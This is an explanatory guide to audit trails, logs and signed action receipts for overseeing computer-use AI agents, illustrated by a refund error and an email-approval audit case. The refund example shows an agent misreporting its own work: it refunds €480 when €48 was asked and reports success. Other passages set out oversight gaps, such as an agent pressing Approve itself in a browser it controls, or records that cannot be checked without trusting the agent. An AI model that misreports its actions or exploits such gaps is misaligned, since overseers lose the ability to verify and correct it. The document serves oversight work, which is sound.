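# Action receipts and audit trails for overseeing computer-use agents

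## What the record of a computer-use agent contains and who relies on it

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a web browser or a desktop computer as a person would, by clicking, typing and running commands. It needs no special connection to the software it uses. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, it can use anything with a graphical interface, from design tools to legacy company software. It acts in real accounts, where it can move money, send messages and change files, often while the person who set the task is doing something else. Anyone who later wants to know what happened has to work from a record, meaning any stored evidence of the run.

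Audit trails are much older than AI agents. NIST's *An Introduction to Computer Security*, a handbook from the US standards agency, lists four uses for them: holding individual users to account, reconstructing events after a failure, detecting intruders and analysing faults. When a clerk alters a payroll file, the operating system writes the log entry, which records the change but doesn't assess how the job went. A computer-use agent also describes its own work. It states what it is about to do, gives reasons and reports what it achieved, and all of this is usually stored in the same file as the record of its clicks. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) considers it a structural fault that the agent writes its own account, because if an attacker or a bug has corrupted the agent, the code that misbehaves also describes what happened.

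### The loop, and the places where someone can write

A computer-use agent consists of a model and a harness. The model chooses actions. The harness is the program around the model that passes it observations, carries out its actions and usually keeps the log.

In a constructed example, a support worker at an online shop tells an agent, working in the shop's admin page, to refund €48.00 on order 4471. The harness sends the model that instruction and a view of the screen, which may be a screenshot or the text and controls of the page. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request for an action, to click the Refund button. The harness performs the click and sends back the result. The model then makes tool calls to click the amount box, type 480.00 and click Confirm. The form accepts the wrong amount because the order came to more than €480, and the next screenshot shows a notice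 that the refund has gone through. The model makes no more tool calls and ends with a message telling the support worker that it has refunded order 4471 as asked.

Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation describes this cycle, and OpenAI and Google describe essentially the same one for their own models. Some details in these descriptions matter a good deal to anyone who later reads the record.

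A tool call is a request that the application still has to execute. In OpenAI's format, a call can have the status "completed", which means that the model has finished generating the call. A reader who sees this status beside a click could easily mistake it for proof that the click happened. The reply to the call may give just as little evidence. Anthropic tells developers that a short text such as "OK" is enough for a click or typed text, and warns that its model sometimes proceeds as if an action had succeeded, without checking that it did.

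The model can also issue several actions at once, typically ending with a screenshot. Typed text then goes into whatever the preceding click selected, and nobody sees the screen in between. If the model had bundled the last steps of the refund this way, the only screenshot after the typing would show the confirmation notice, with the amount box already gone. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI also recommends having the model write a short program that operates the interface. One tool call may then contain a loop and dozens of clicks, and unless the environment logs them individually, the record contains only the program and its printed output.

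At each point in the cycle some party other than the harness is in a position to write as well.

| Moment in the run | Who can write, besides the harness | What the entry could hold for order 4471 |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction arrives | The chat or ticket system it came through | "Refund €48.00", the worker's account, the time |
| The harness calls the model | The model's provider, or a proxy on the connection | The screenshot sent, and the request to type 480.00 |
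| The harness acts on the screen | The browser, operating system or sandbox | The keystrokes, the page request, any program started |
| Someone approves the action | An authorization server, which issues permissions | Who approved, when, and for what amount |
| The shop's system changes | The shop's server or its payment provider | A refund of €480.00 |

In practice these other parties seldom write records meant for this purpose. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and three kept an append-only log that the running software wrote about itself. The harnesses they then tested were coding tools, but a second account is equally possible for an agent in a browser, because any harness has to call the model and act on something,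 and another party can observe either step. These parties will see different things. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, suggest that the deployer's logs do more to explain an agent's overall behaviour, while a tool provider's logs give a better view of what the tool did to the world.

### Log, transcript, trace, audit trail, receipt

Writers in the field use these words loosely, and sometimes interchangeably, so it helps to fix them.

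"Log" is the broadest of these terms. NIST's *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (2023) defines it as a record of events within an organisation's computing assets. The harness's debugging file and the shop server's list of page requests are both logs. A record can be a log even if it is incomplete or an outsider couldn't follow it.

A transcript records what passed between the harness and the model during one run: messages, tool calls, tool outputs, and the model's reasoning where the provider exposes it. Anthropic calls it the complete record of a trial, which is right for evaluations if "complete" means everything the model received and sent. It contains only the parts of the shop's database that appeared in a screenshot. For order 4471, the transcript contains both the instruction to refund 48.00 and the request to type 480.00, so a patient reader could find the mistake there.

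The trace is what the system shows to a person. Anthropic uses "trace" as another word for transcript, but the narrower sense is more useful here. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to the plan, the descriptions of actions and motives, the summaries and the screenshots that an interface shows its user. A trace of the refund might contain the line "Entered the refund amount and confirmed", which is accurate but doesn't give the amount.

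An audit trail lets people who were not present work out what happened. NIST asks that it establish what events occurred and who or what caused them, and that each entry give the time, the user, the command and the result. According to NIST's handbook, a command's options and parameters are also worth recording, since an investigator learns far less from "deleted a file" than from knowing that the file was a log. An entry that reads "submitted a refund" is similarly incomplete without its details. For a computer-use agent, the trail also has to link the keystrokes to the person the agent acted for and to whatever permission covered the action.

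The action receipt is the newest of the five. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) proposes small signed records, each identifying the agent, the action it attempted, the time, the policy decision and the outcome. The signature is a cryptographic value that lets a reader detect later changes and tie the record to a key. The specification *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) requires a longer list of contents, including the action's parameters, the human and the agent behind it, the policy that matched, any approval, and the result. Other formats certify only the decision. A receipt under the draft *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026) records who made the decision, which tool it concerned, the policy result and the time. It could show that a checkpoint let the refund through without showing that any money moved. These are all proposals, and several are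 Internet-Drafts, which are working documents and not standards.

The word "receipt" is slightly misleading. A shopper's receipt comes from the shop, but Figuera's survey of receipt formats finds that the key for signing an agent's receipt usually sits with the agent, its platform or a proxy that its operator runs. The survey proposes that the service receiving the action sign instead. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) says only that a receipt attests what an agent "was recorded as doing".

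### Four questions to ask of a record

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five questions an auditor has to answer: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence deserves trust. For an agent that works through a screen, "what happened" needs to be split in two, because an action and its effect can easily differ. Context and responsibility can then be covered largely under permission, which leaves four questions: what the agent did, what effect it had, whether it was permitted, and whether the evidence deserves trust.

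The agent typed 480.00 into the amount box and confirmed. The transcript shows this, provided the harness kept the arguments of each call. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query, so no one can reconstruct the action.

The agent's own account is least reliable on what effect an action had. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In one study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant believed a log that listed three items added to a shopping cart, when the cart in the browser held two. OpenAI's sample programs take the safer approach of reading the page themselves before they report success.

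Checking the outcome also takes care. A sample test for a refund agent in Anthropic's article checks that a refund has the status "processed" and, separately, that the amount in the tool call is no more than 100. The €480 refund would pass the status check but fail the limit. A refund of €84 instead of €48 would pass both, because neither check compares the amount with the request. Comparing the shop's own refund entry with the instruction settles whether order 4471 was refunded correctly.

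**Did anyone permit it?** An action can be checked against at least two standards, the user's instruction and the organization's rules. The support worker asked for a refund of €48.00, so the agent departed from its instruction when it refunded €480. If the shop lets support staff refund up to €500 without a second signature, the agent broke no shop rule. Even a recorded approval may not cover the action taken. If the worker had clicked Yes in a dialog reading "Issue refund on order 4471?", the record would contain a genuine approval but nothing tying it to €480. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, works through a similar invented case, in which an agent's chat interface logs a user's confirmation of an email but the authorization server holds no grant (issued permission) covering it. The email violates the firm's policy, whatever the user meant by the click. Compliance can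 also be undecidable. Nian and colleagues prove that this happens when every relevant entry lacks a field that the rule depends on, however many other events the log holds.

A record has integrity if its entries have not changed since they were written, and it is complete if it includes everything that happened within its stated scope. A complete list of browser clicks may therefore omit a shell command that the same agent ran. Signatures and hash chains, which link each entry to the one before it, protect integrity, but they cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. In another of Zhao's examples, an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three external emails with attachments, while the company's mail gateway lists four from the same account. Examining the three entries would not reveal the fourth email, and even the gateway's list does not show whether the agent sent it by another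 route, the log lost the entry, or a person was using the account.

An authentic entry can still be false. Auditors of company accounts check occurrence, meaning whether the recorded events really happened, separately from completeness, and Zhao applies the same distinction to agents. The agent's closing message about order 4471 is authentic even though the refund was ten times too large. The model produced the message, the harness stored it unaltered, and a signature over it would verify.

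### Who reads it

The support worker reads the record first and has the least time to do it. Before she closes the ticket, she needs to see easily how much money left the shop's account. A summary of the agent's steps can make that amount harder to find.

The operator, the organisation that runs the agent, employs reviewers who look across many runs and rarely read one in full. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, rank current risk signals and the status of escalated cases as an operator's top needs. For the shop, an automatic comparison of requested and refunded amounts would probably help more than a narrative, however long.

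An outside investigator arrives later and knows much less. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell et al., 2025) groups the evidence such a person needs into activity logs, system documentation (with access to the system where necessary), and information about the tools the agent used. Someone investigating the refund would want the exact model and harness version, the system prompt, and the state of the order page before, during and after the typing. A screenshot, or a DOM diff comparing the page's internal structure before and after an action, might show the state of the page. Some facts lie outside any one run. For example, the paper notes that browser snapshots may not reveal whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

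Courts and regulators care more than the others about where a record came from and who could have altered it. The NIST handbook said that integrity matters especially when logs serve as legal evidence, and suggested that this might require printing and signing them every day. In the European Union, Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use, and a shop's refund assistant may well not. Zhao objects that the article requires logging without indicating which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them.

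The agent's action also affects the customer, who never dealt with the agent and now holds €432 that the shop will want back. Shi and DiFranzo argue that people in this position may need only four things: the action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible and a way to have it corrected. They seldom appear to get them. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents that the two researchers examined, 37 clearly described monitoring traces, and one clearly described a way for users or affected people to contest an action. The sample was hand-picked and covers only what developers publish, so private arrangements may be better.

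One document can hardly serve all of these people, because a full transcript exposes other customers' data and a summary short enough for the support worker omits details the investigator needs. Shi and DiFranzo recommend separate views that share an identifier for each action. The support worker would then see "€480.00 refunded", and the investigator could use the same identifier to open the tool call that entered the amount.

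## Deciding what the record must settle and how long to keep it

The shop can trace its €480 refund because the harness kept the arguments of each tool call and the shop's own system kept the refund entry. If the harness had stored only a screenshot at the start and end of each run, the shop would know that the wrong amount had left its account but not where the error occurred. Somebody has to choose what to store before anything goes wrong, and it makes sense to start with the claims about the agent that a customer, an auditor or a court may later want to check.

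### Writing a claim that a record can settle

Operators make such statements in sales documents, answers to buyers and incident reports. Some of them, like "our agent is safe", are too vague to check against any log. Zhao calls a claim auditable once it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed to check it, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Each record must have a named writer, because a reader's trust in it depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it. The record must also be obtainable, so a log the vendor won't hand over doesn't count.

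The definition adapts a step from accountancy. Before agreeing to check a statement, an auditor working under the international standard ISAE 3000 asks whether suitable criteria exist and whether the evidence is available. Zhao wants all four elements fixed before anyone reaches a verdict. Otherwise, an operator could read the logs first and narrow the claim to fit them, for instance by leaving out the week in which the agent misbehaved.

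An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action in scope met a policy. The verdict is "contradicted" when the records show that at least one authenticated action in scope broke the policy. If the breach is an absence, such as an approval that nobody gave, the record that should hold the approval must be complete for the relevant period, because otherwise the approval may have been given and its entry lost. The verdict is "supported" when there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope and that each action complied. In all other cases the verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor has to name the record that would have settled the claim.

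The two firm verdicts need different amounts of evidence. One unapproved email refutes the claim that every email had approval, but supporting that claim requires accounting for every email, including any the agent failed to log. An operator who wanted to claim only that 99% of emails had approval would need a different decision rule. Zhao sets aside both sampling and materiality (how large an error must be before it matters), and so doesn't supply one.

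Zhao also works out what it would take to check several claims that operators commonly make:

| What the operator states | What could settle it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented" | Version identifiers in the run's record for the model, the tool definitions and each control, matched against those in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the controls around it |
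| "Every external action is logged" | A comparison, in both directions, with an independent record that every such action must reach | An action that bypassed every recorded path |
| "A person approves every external transmission" | A user-approved grant covering each action and its arguments, valid when the action ran | What the person understood |
| "The agent follows policy P" | The policy's text and version, applied to the logged actions and the grants | Rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
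| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" | Signatures, a checkpoint (a fingerprint of the log) that another party holds, and a record the agent doesn't write | That nobody could tamper with the log; events that no second record covers |

For the shop, a claim in this form might be that every refund the agent issued in June matched the amount in the support ticket, under version 2 of the refund rules. The named writers would be the ticket system, the harness and the payment provider. To check this claim, the shop would need to store the ticket's number and amount, the amount the agent typed, the refund's number and amount, and something that links the three entries. It wouldn't need the model's reasoning or a screenshot of every click, though either could help explain an error that the comparison finds.

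### The email claim in five states of evidence

In Zhao's worked case, a firm's agent is allowed to read one matter folder, summarise it and email documents. The firm states that "a person approves every external email", but that statement does not specify a policy version, period, record or writer.

The rewritten version refers to policy P-7, version 3, which requires every email with an attachment that leaves the firm to fall within a grant from the authorization server. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash, a fingerprint that changes if the file does. A signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out, and permissions that the agent obtains on its own behalf don't count. The claim is then that all the agent's external emails with attachments in March met this policy. This is much narrower than the original claim. It excludes emails without attachments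 and allows one approval to cover several documents for the same recipient, and a client who read the firm's original sentence would probably not have guessed either.

The agent keeps its own log, the authorization server logs grants, and a mail gateway that every external email must pass through logs deliveries. The case then varies the evidence available to the auditor.

In the first state, the auditor has only the configuration. It allows the agent to email any domain, although the task involves only one outside lawyer, and it includes an approval step. The auditor can see from this what the agent could do, but the configuration contains no emails, so the auditor cannot determine whether the claim about March is true.

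The next example, an email labelled tx-19, has all three records. At 10:02:11, the authorization server logged that a user, alvarez, had approved a grant for this recipient and attachment. The agent's entry at 10:02:14 refers to the same grant. A second later, the gateway logged the delivery with a matching hash that it had computed itself. This email met the policy, but the auditor still has to match every other delivery in the same way to support the March claim.

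Email tx-23 went to a press address on 6 March. The agent's entry includes a confirmation from its chat interface under alvarez's account but cites no grant. The gateway confirms the delivery. The server's log is complete for the period in which anyone could have issued a grant, and it contains none that fits. Delivery without a matching grant contradicts the March claim, even if the agent behaved well for the rest of the month, but alvarez may still have wanted the email sent.

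There is less evidence about tx-31. The agent's entry lists no grant and lacks the correlation identifier that would link it to other records, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it migrated its storage. No surviving record contains an approval, but alvarez may have given one during the missing hour, so the email is undecidable rather than a violation. Zhao would have the auditor report the lost log separately, as a record-keeping failure.

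In the last state, the agent's signed log lists three emails but the gateway's lists four. Here too, the record isn't enough to tell whether the agent sent the fourth email, because the agent shares its account and the gateway doesn't record which program sent each message. The ordinary repairs are to have the gateway log the sending program and to have a party outside the firm hold a checkpoint of the agent's log.

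All of these records are invented. Zhao ran no agent and says that nobody has tested the method. A test would plant known violations in a complete set of records, remove fields or whole logs, and measure how often auditors reached the right verdict, how often they wrongly reported a contradiction, and how long each check took. Until someone does this, the five states are best read as a careful logical argument.

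The argument also rests on assumptions that a real deployment may not meet. In Zhao's model, the agent and its operators may leave actions out of their log but never invent any. The model also assumes that outside writers accurately record whatever passes through them, and that an approval under an account comes from the account's holder. The last assumption looks the weakest for a computer-use agent, because such an agent often works inside its user's logged-in session. The chapter doesn't cover privacy or chains of agents that delegate to one another, and a verdict under it does not establish legal compliance or liability.

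### Why a click on Yes is not a grant

Email tx-23 broke the policy even though somebody had apparently clicked Yes. When an agent asks for confirmation in its own window, the harness draws the dialog, receives the click and writes the log entry. The party under audit therefore controls every step, and a bug in the harness could produce the same entry with no person present.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent would get a grant using OAuth, the protocol behind most "allow this app to access your account" pages. The agent sends the user to the authorization server, where the user signs in, preferably with a passkey, and explicitly approves the access, so the agent never needs the user's password. The server gives the agent a code. The agent then proves its own identity and exchanges the code for an access token, which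 identifies both the agent and the person it acts for.

For approvals in the middle of a task, the draft suggests a push notification to the user's phone. This seems especially wise for computer-use agents, because an agent might be able to press Approve itself if the approval page opened in a browser it controls. The draft says that confirmations in an agent's own interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and requires the agent to tie them to a grant from the server. It also says that the existing protocol for such notifications does not fit approvals during a task very well and may need more design work.

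Even a genuine grant can be too broad. Permission to "send email" covers the press as well as the outside lawyer, and permission to "issue refunds" covers €480 as well as €48. The firm's own policy, P-7, requires a grant to name the recipient and the attachment, since the IETF draft leaves policy to each deployment. But the draft does describe transaction tokens, which are close to what the shop needs. A transaction token is a short-lived credential for one transaction. It can include the amount, and nobody can reuse it with a different amount. These tokens are meant to pass authority safely between the internal parts of a service, so the shop would have to build the check on the amount into its refund system. With a token for €48.00 and a server that checked it, the agent's attempt to refund €480.00 would have failed.

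That condition is hard to meet for agents that work through a screen. An admin page usually accepts whatever a logged-in session submits, without checking whether a person or an agent pressed the button or what amount anyone approved. Zhao recommends sending consequential actions through a component that the agent doesn't control, and having the gateway in the email case check for a grant before it delivers. For the shop, this might mean that the agent can fill in the refund form but a separate service releases the money.

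Some people prefer to have a person approve each action as it comes. Zhao argues that this may invite automation bias, the tendency to go along with what a machine proposes, and that one approval for a defined batch is just as checkable. With batch approval, the person sees a list of files and recipients instead of each email, and neither method produces evidence of what the person understood.

The approval also has to be logged in enough detail. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues sets a minimum for each audit event, which includes the agent, the person it acts for, the resource, the action requested, the decision and the time. Zhao points out that this omits the arguments that determine an action's effect. An entry could show that a refund in the order system was allowed and meet the minimum without giving the amount. The shop's dispute is about the amount, so an operator who follows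 the draft still has to add that field.

### What EU law requires, and from when

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. For these systems, Article 12 requires automatic recording. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be in a position to know where it falls short and to keep the risk of automation bias in mind. A log showing that they clicked to confirm each action doesn't prove that they could do either.

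In the Act's 2024 wording, Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market, to keep the logs it generates for a period appropriate to its purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, can override both requirements, and each applies only to logs under the party's own control. If different companies run a computer-use agent's model, harness and browser, each could keep its own logs for six months without anyone holding a record of the whole run.

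None of this applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It delayed the high-risk duties by sixteen months for the uses in Annex III, to December 2027, and by a year for the products in Annex I. Operators choosing a logging system today have about a year before the first of these duties applies.

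Annex III includes AI in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An agent that opens job applications in a recruiter's browser and ranks the candidates would fall under employment. The Act exempts some systems within the listed fields if they perform only a narrow procedural task and don't profile people, so an agent that copies applicants' addresses from one form to another might be exempt.

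General-purpose agents are hard to classify under this scheme because a user can give them a new purpose in a sentence. If the shop's manager told the refund agent to shortlist applicants for a warehouse job, Annex III would cover that use. An organisation that changes a system's intended purpose in this way can legally become its provider and take on the provider's duties. The safe course for an operator is to forbid such tasks or to keep the logs those tasks would require.

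### The standards behind the law are still drafts

Article 12 is short, and three documents in progress are meant to fill in the practice it leaves open, or part of it.

The broadest is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of international standard 24970 on AI system logging. It makes risk the main basis for deciding which events to log. It also requires technical documentation of the reasons for those choices, any privacy constraints, how long the organisation retains data and what happens when the log's memory fills up. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the text reached its final-draft stage in spring 2026, and Zhao found it still at that stage in September.

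CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, numbered prEN 18229-1, is the European companion and refers to the ISO/IEC text for part of its content. It went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and by late September its listed status was "under approval". The standards body VDE says it is intended for harmonisation under the AI Act. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, organisations that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Publication is planned for 30 May 2027, about six months before the Annex III duties begin.

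The CEN draft may not help settle disputes over single actions. It describes traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how a system was functioning, well enough to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet that standard and still be useless in a dispute over order 4471. The draft also counts property damage as harm only if it can lead to injury to someone's health or interfere with fundamental rights, so a shop's loss of €432 would probably not qualify. It defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", while most writers on signed logs mean only that nobody has changed the entries. Vendors who promise integrity should say which meaning they intend.

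The third document is the IETF's work on agent identity, the source of the rules on grants and confirmations. The individual draft by Kasselman and colleagues became inactive in September 2026, when a working-group text, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, replaced it. The newer text still contains the rule on confirmations, which Zhao quotes from it. A "MUST" in the draft binds only those who choose to implement it. There are still many proposals at this level. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose a separate design in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, arguing that existing audit mechanisms often capture isolated events.

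An operator can't sensibly wait for the drafts to be finalised. They already agree on timestamps, stable identifiers, protection against tampering and a stated retention policy, so building those in now carries little risk. Each organisation must still make the harder decision about which claims its records should be able to settle.

### How long to keep the record

Six months is the legal minimum for keeping logs from high-risk systems, but it is a poor guide for other systems. CEN's draft offers a better starting point. Where a harm would be irreversible, it has the organisation keep logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it. The same reasoning applies to reversible errors. A customer who received €432 too much has no reason to complain, and the shop may notice only when it closes its annual accounts. A rejected job applicant might learn of grounds for a complaint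 a year later. Organisations should keep logs for the longest time a problem could plausibly take to discover, plus some time to investigate it.

The records behind one claim also have to survive together, because the shortest retention period among them limits what anyone can prove. In the case of email tx-23, if the firm deletes the grant log, nobody can establish that a grant was missing, and under Zhao's rules a contradicted claim becomes undecidable. Deleting the agent's log has the same effect, because the gateway's log shows only a shared account and doesn't identify the sender. If the firm deletes the gateway's log, the agent's own entry and the complete grant log still contradict the claim, but the firm can never again support a claim about March because it has lost its independent list of what was sent.

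This gives an operator a reason to delete records early if it has something to hide. Zhao asks who should bear the uncertainty when a record doesn't show what happened, but doesn't answer. A buyer can settle this in the contract, for example by treating a disputed action as unauthorised if the operator can't produce a record it promised to keep. That would be harsh on an operator who lost an hour of logs in a storage migration, but the operator, unlike the buyer, is able to back them up.

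Other parties decide how long to keep the copies outside the operator's control. The model's provider receives every screenshot the harness sends, so it could serve as a second writer of the record. But it keeps those requests only as long as its terms and the customer's settings provide, and under some business agreements it keeps nothing. Operators often choose such terms for good privacy reasons without noticing that they have given up an independent record. If a claim depends on the provider's copy or on a cloud browser's session log, somebody has to export it before it is deleted.

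### What to leave out, and who may look

Keeping everything for years would reduce these problems but create others. A screenshot of the shop's admin page shows the customer's name, address and past orders, and perhaps the next customer's. Screenshots can also capture one-time codes, access keys and private messages unrelated to the task. Blurring them wouldn't remove passwords from the record, because the login form shows only dots while the tool call that typed the password contains it in plain text.

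Credentials in a log are an immediate danger. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds an access token in a log file and uses it for a new, larger transaction. They recommend logging a token's identifier or hash and never the token itself. There is hardly any reason to log passwords either. The harness can fill in a stored secret without passing it through the model, and can log which secret it used.

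For other personal data the choice is more open, and an operator has roughly four options.

An organization can store full transcripts and screenshots for the whole retention period, with encryption and tight access. According to an ISO/IEC draft, developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and an incident may raise a claim that nobody thought to record. The drawbacks are the cost of storage, the damage if someone steals the archive, and data-protection law, which in the EU allows personal data to be kept only as long as its purpose requires.

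The operator can instead store only the fields needed to support its claims, as Zhao suggests for the second writer's record. Under policy P-7, for example, the recipient and the attachment's hash are enough to check an approval, so nobody has to keep the document. But a hash doesn't reveal what a file contains. If a client later alleges that the attachment contained another client's data, the auditor needs the file itself and can use the hash only to confirm that it is the right one. Hashing also does little to hide short values. Anyone can compute the hash of every amount up to €1,000 and see which one matches, so the harness should mix in a secret value before hashing.

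Redaction is the third route, and its timing matters a great deal. If the harness masks data before writing, the sensitive version never reaches the disk, but mistakes are permanent. A filter that removes long numbers to catch payment cards might also remove the order number that links the refund to its ticket. The audited party also controls the filter. If the operator instead stores the original under seal and masks the copy that reviewers see, a filter mistake does no lasting harm, but the original could still be stolen or have to be handed over in a lawsuit. Redacting a signed entry afterwards usually breaks the signature. The operator can avoid this by encrypting each customer's data under its own key and signing the encrypted form. Destroying the key then makes the content unreadable, and the signature still verifies.

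The fourth option combines retention periods and is probably the best for most operators. The operator keeps the full record for a few weeks or months, long enough for routine review to find most problems, and keeps the arguments, grants and identifiers for years. When a complaint or an alarm comes in, the operator suspends deletion for the runs concerned. The weakness is that a problem may surface after the screenshots have been deleted. In the shop's case, the remaining fields would still show that the agent typed 480.00, but perhaps not whether the page had misled it.

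Access needs deciding at the same time, because Zhao's definition requires that someone outside may read the record. ISO/IEC's draft has organisations consider readers' different purposes when protecting logs. A developer fixing a fault in the harness can usually work from the sequence of clicks, without customers' names. An outside auditor may need the names and can work under a confidentiality agreement, which the parties should sign before there is a dispute. Zhao advises buyers to ask whether they, or an auditor they appoint, can obtain each record the vendor's claims rely on.

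The log should also record which runs the operator deleted, when, and under which rule, so that a later reader who finds no records for 6 March can tell whether they were deleted on schedule or lost.

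## Capturing the screen, the page and the system

A record of the refund on order 4471 can draw on screen captures, copies of the page's structure, the clicks and keystrokes the harness sent, the browser's traffic with the shop's server, and operating system events. Each source misses things that another contains, and some recordings that look thorough don't include the refund amount.

### Screenshots and video

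Most harnesses already take screenshots for the model to work from, so keeping them requires little beyond storage. A stored screenshot is evidence of what the display contained at one moment. If the same file went to the model, it is also evidence of the model's visual input. A harness that shrinks images before sending them should keep the shrunken copy or the scale factor, since the model's click coordinates refer to the shrunken image.

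The harness should take its own screenshot after every action rather than wait for the model to ask for one, because a model that bundles its actions may leave no picture of the amount. But each screenshot shows only the visible part of one page. It doesn't identify the element under the pointer or the address to which a form will send its data.

Video records what happens between screenshots. Instead of video, Browserbase, a company that hosts browsers for agents, at first used rrweb, an open-source library that records changes to a page's structure and rebuilds the page from them later. Pages with nested frames or video players came out incomplete, and some replays looked right but were wrong, since a session replayed days later could show the weather or time on the day of the replay. The system that replaced rrweb, announced in *Session Recordings* (2026), takes a picture whenever the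 screen changes, timestamps it to a fraction of a second and turns the pictures into video on other machines.

rrweb's documentation, by contrast, calls its replay "pixel perfect". Browserbase has a new feature to promote, but it is also admitting that its old one misled customers, which makes its account fairly credible. For an audit, though, video has the same weakness as a screenshot: it doesn't show what lay behind the pixels.

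### DOM snapshots and diffs

A DOM diff compares versions of the Document Object Model, the tree of elements that makes up a web page. A snapshot copies the whole tree. Playwright, a library for controlling browsers, takes up to three snapshots per action, according to its *Trace viewer* documentation: when the program calls the action, at the moment of the input, and afterwards. The snapshot taken at the moment of the input marks the clicked element and the exact point of the click.

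Suppose that part of the shop's refund page looks like this just before the agent clicks Confirm:

```html
<span id="payment-status">Paid</span>
<button id="confirm">Confirm</button>
```

And like this just after:

```html
<span id="payment-status">Partly refunded</span>
<div role="alert">Refund issued</div>
```

The diff has three entries: the status text changed, the button disappeared and a notice appeared. Together they are good evidence that the page reported a refund, but they don't include the amount.

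A diff of the page before and after the typing might well be empty, because browsers keep typed text apart from the page's markup. BestHub's *Turn Web Interactions into Video* points out that MutationObserver, the standard tool for watching the DOM, doesn't report typed text. A recorder also has to listen for input events or read each field's current value. Some sites copy the value into the markup, and the diff would then contain 480.00, but an operator can't assume every site does this.

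Diffs miss other content too. Maps, design tools and some spreadsheets draw on a canvas, which is a single DOM element however much it displays. By default, rrweb doesn't record what the canvas displays. It also skips frames embedded from other sites unless someone turns on an option and loads the recorder inside each frame. Payment forms often sit in such frames, and a shop can't install a recorder in a payment company's page.

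Changes that happen only on the server don't appear either. If the payment provider rejected the refund an hour later, an open order page might keep showing "Refund issued" until someone reloaded it.

Busy pages produce too many entries, because adverts, countdowns and rotating banners keep changing. In *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), Jiang, Liu and colleagues reduce the noise by watching only for added or removed elements, changed text, and changes to attributes that affect meaning or use, such as a link's address or whether a button works. Adverts still set off their monitor. Stricter filtering is risky for an audit, because a style change alone can make an invisible element clickable. It is safer to store every change and filter only the copy that people read.

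### The accessibility tree

Browsers and desktop systems also maintain an accessibility tree for screen readers. It lists controls by role, name and state, so the amount box might appear as a text box named "Amount" with the value 480.00. The tree is much easier to read than the DOM and also works for desktop programs if their developers have labelled the controls. The recorder behind *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026), built to study how people use computers, saves the tree alongside its log of clicks and page events.

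The tree may not show that a pop-up is covering a button, and it can omit controls that are unlabelled or drawn on a canvas. Software also tends to shorten it. *VeriCUA* (2026), which checks agents' runs after they finish, reduces each element to one line, cuts names to 110 characters and drops unnamed elements that have no properties. That makes sense for a checker that can process only a limited amount of text, but it could cut a warning from a long label. The operator should therefore keep the full tree.

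### Clicks and keystrokes

A tool call is only a request, so something else has to record the input itself as it passes to the browser or desktop. *EchoPath* (2026) does this with a wrapper around the program that moves the mouse and presses the keys. It says agents' own logs and event streams aren't stable enough to replay a task from. The wrapper gives each run its own directory, with screenshots and separate files for actions and for the times when the agent only looked at the screen.

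A click logged only as position (612, 408) is hard to interpret a month later, when nobody knows how large the window was or what was at that spot. The entry should therefore also record the application, the window and the element under the pointer. For a drag, the *A11y-CUA Dataset* recorder stores these details for both the start and the end point.

A record of typed text needs to include the name of the field that received it and the field's final value. Some amount boxes insert the decimal point automatically, so typing 4800 produces 48.00. If the model typed the amount in the wrong format for the shop's box, the keystrokes and the final value together would explain the tenfold error. Neither proves that the shop's server accepted the amount.

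### Network requests and responses

When the agent clicked Confirm, the browser sent the server a request, which would normally contain the order number and the amount. Browsers can log such requests in a common file format called HTTP Archive (HAR). Playwright's traces include the headers and bodies of requests and responses.

A request body with an amount of 480.00 proves that the browser sent that amount to the server, whatever was on the screen. The response might contain a refund number and the status "processed". This is the strongest evidence of the outcome the agent's machine can supply, but it doesn't prove that the money moved, because the traffic between the shop's server and the payment provider never passes through the browser. The refund number is perhaps the most valuable field to keep, because somebody can use it to look up the provider's own entry.

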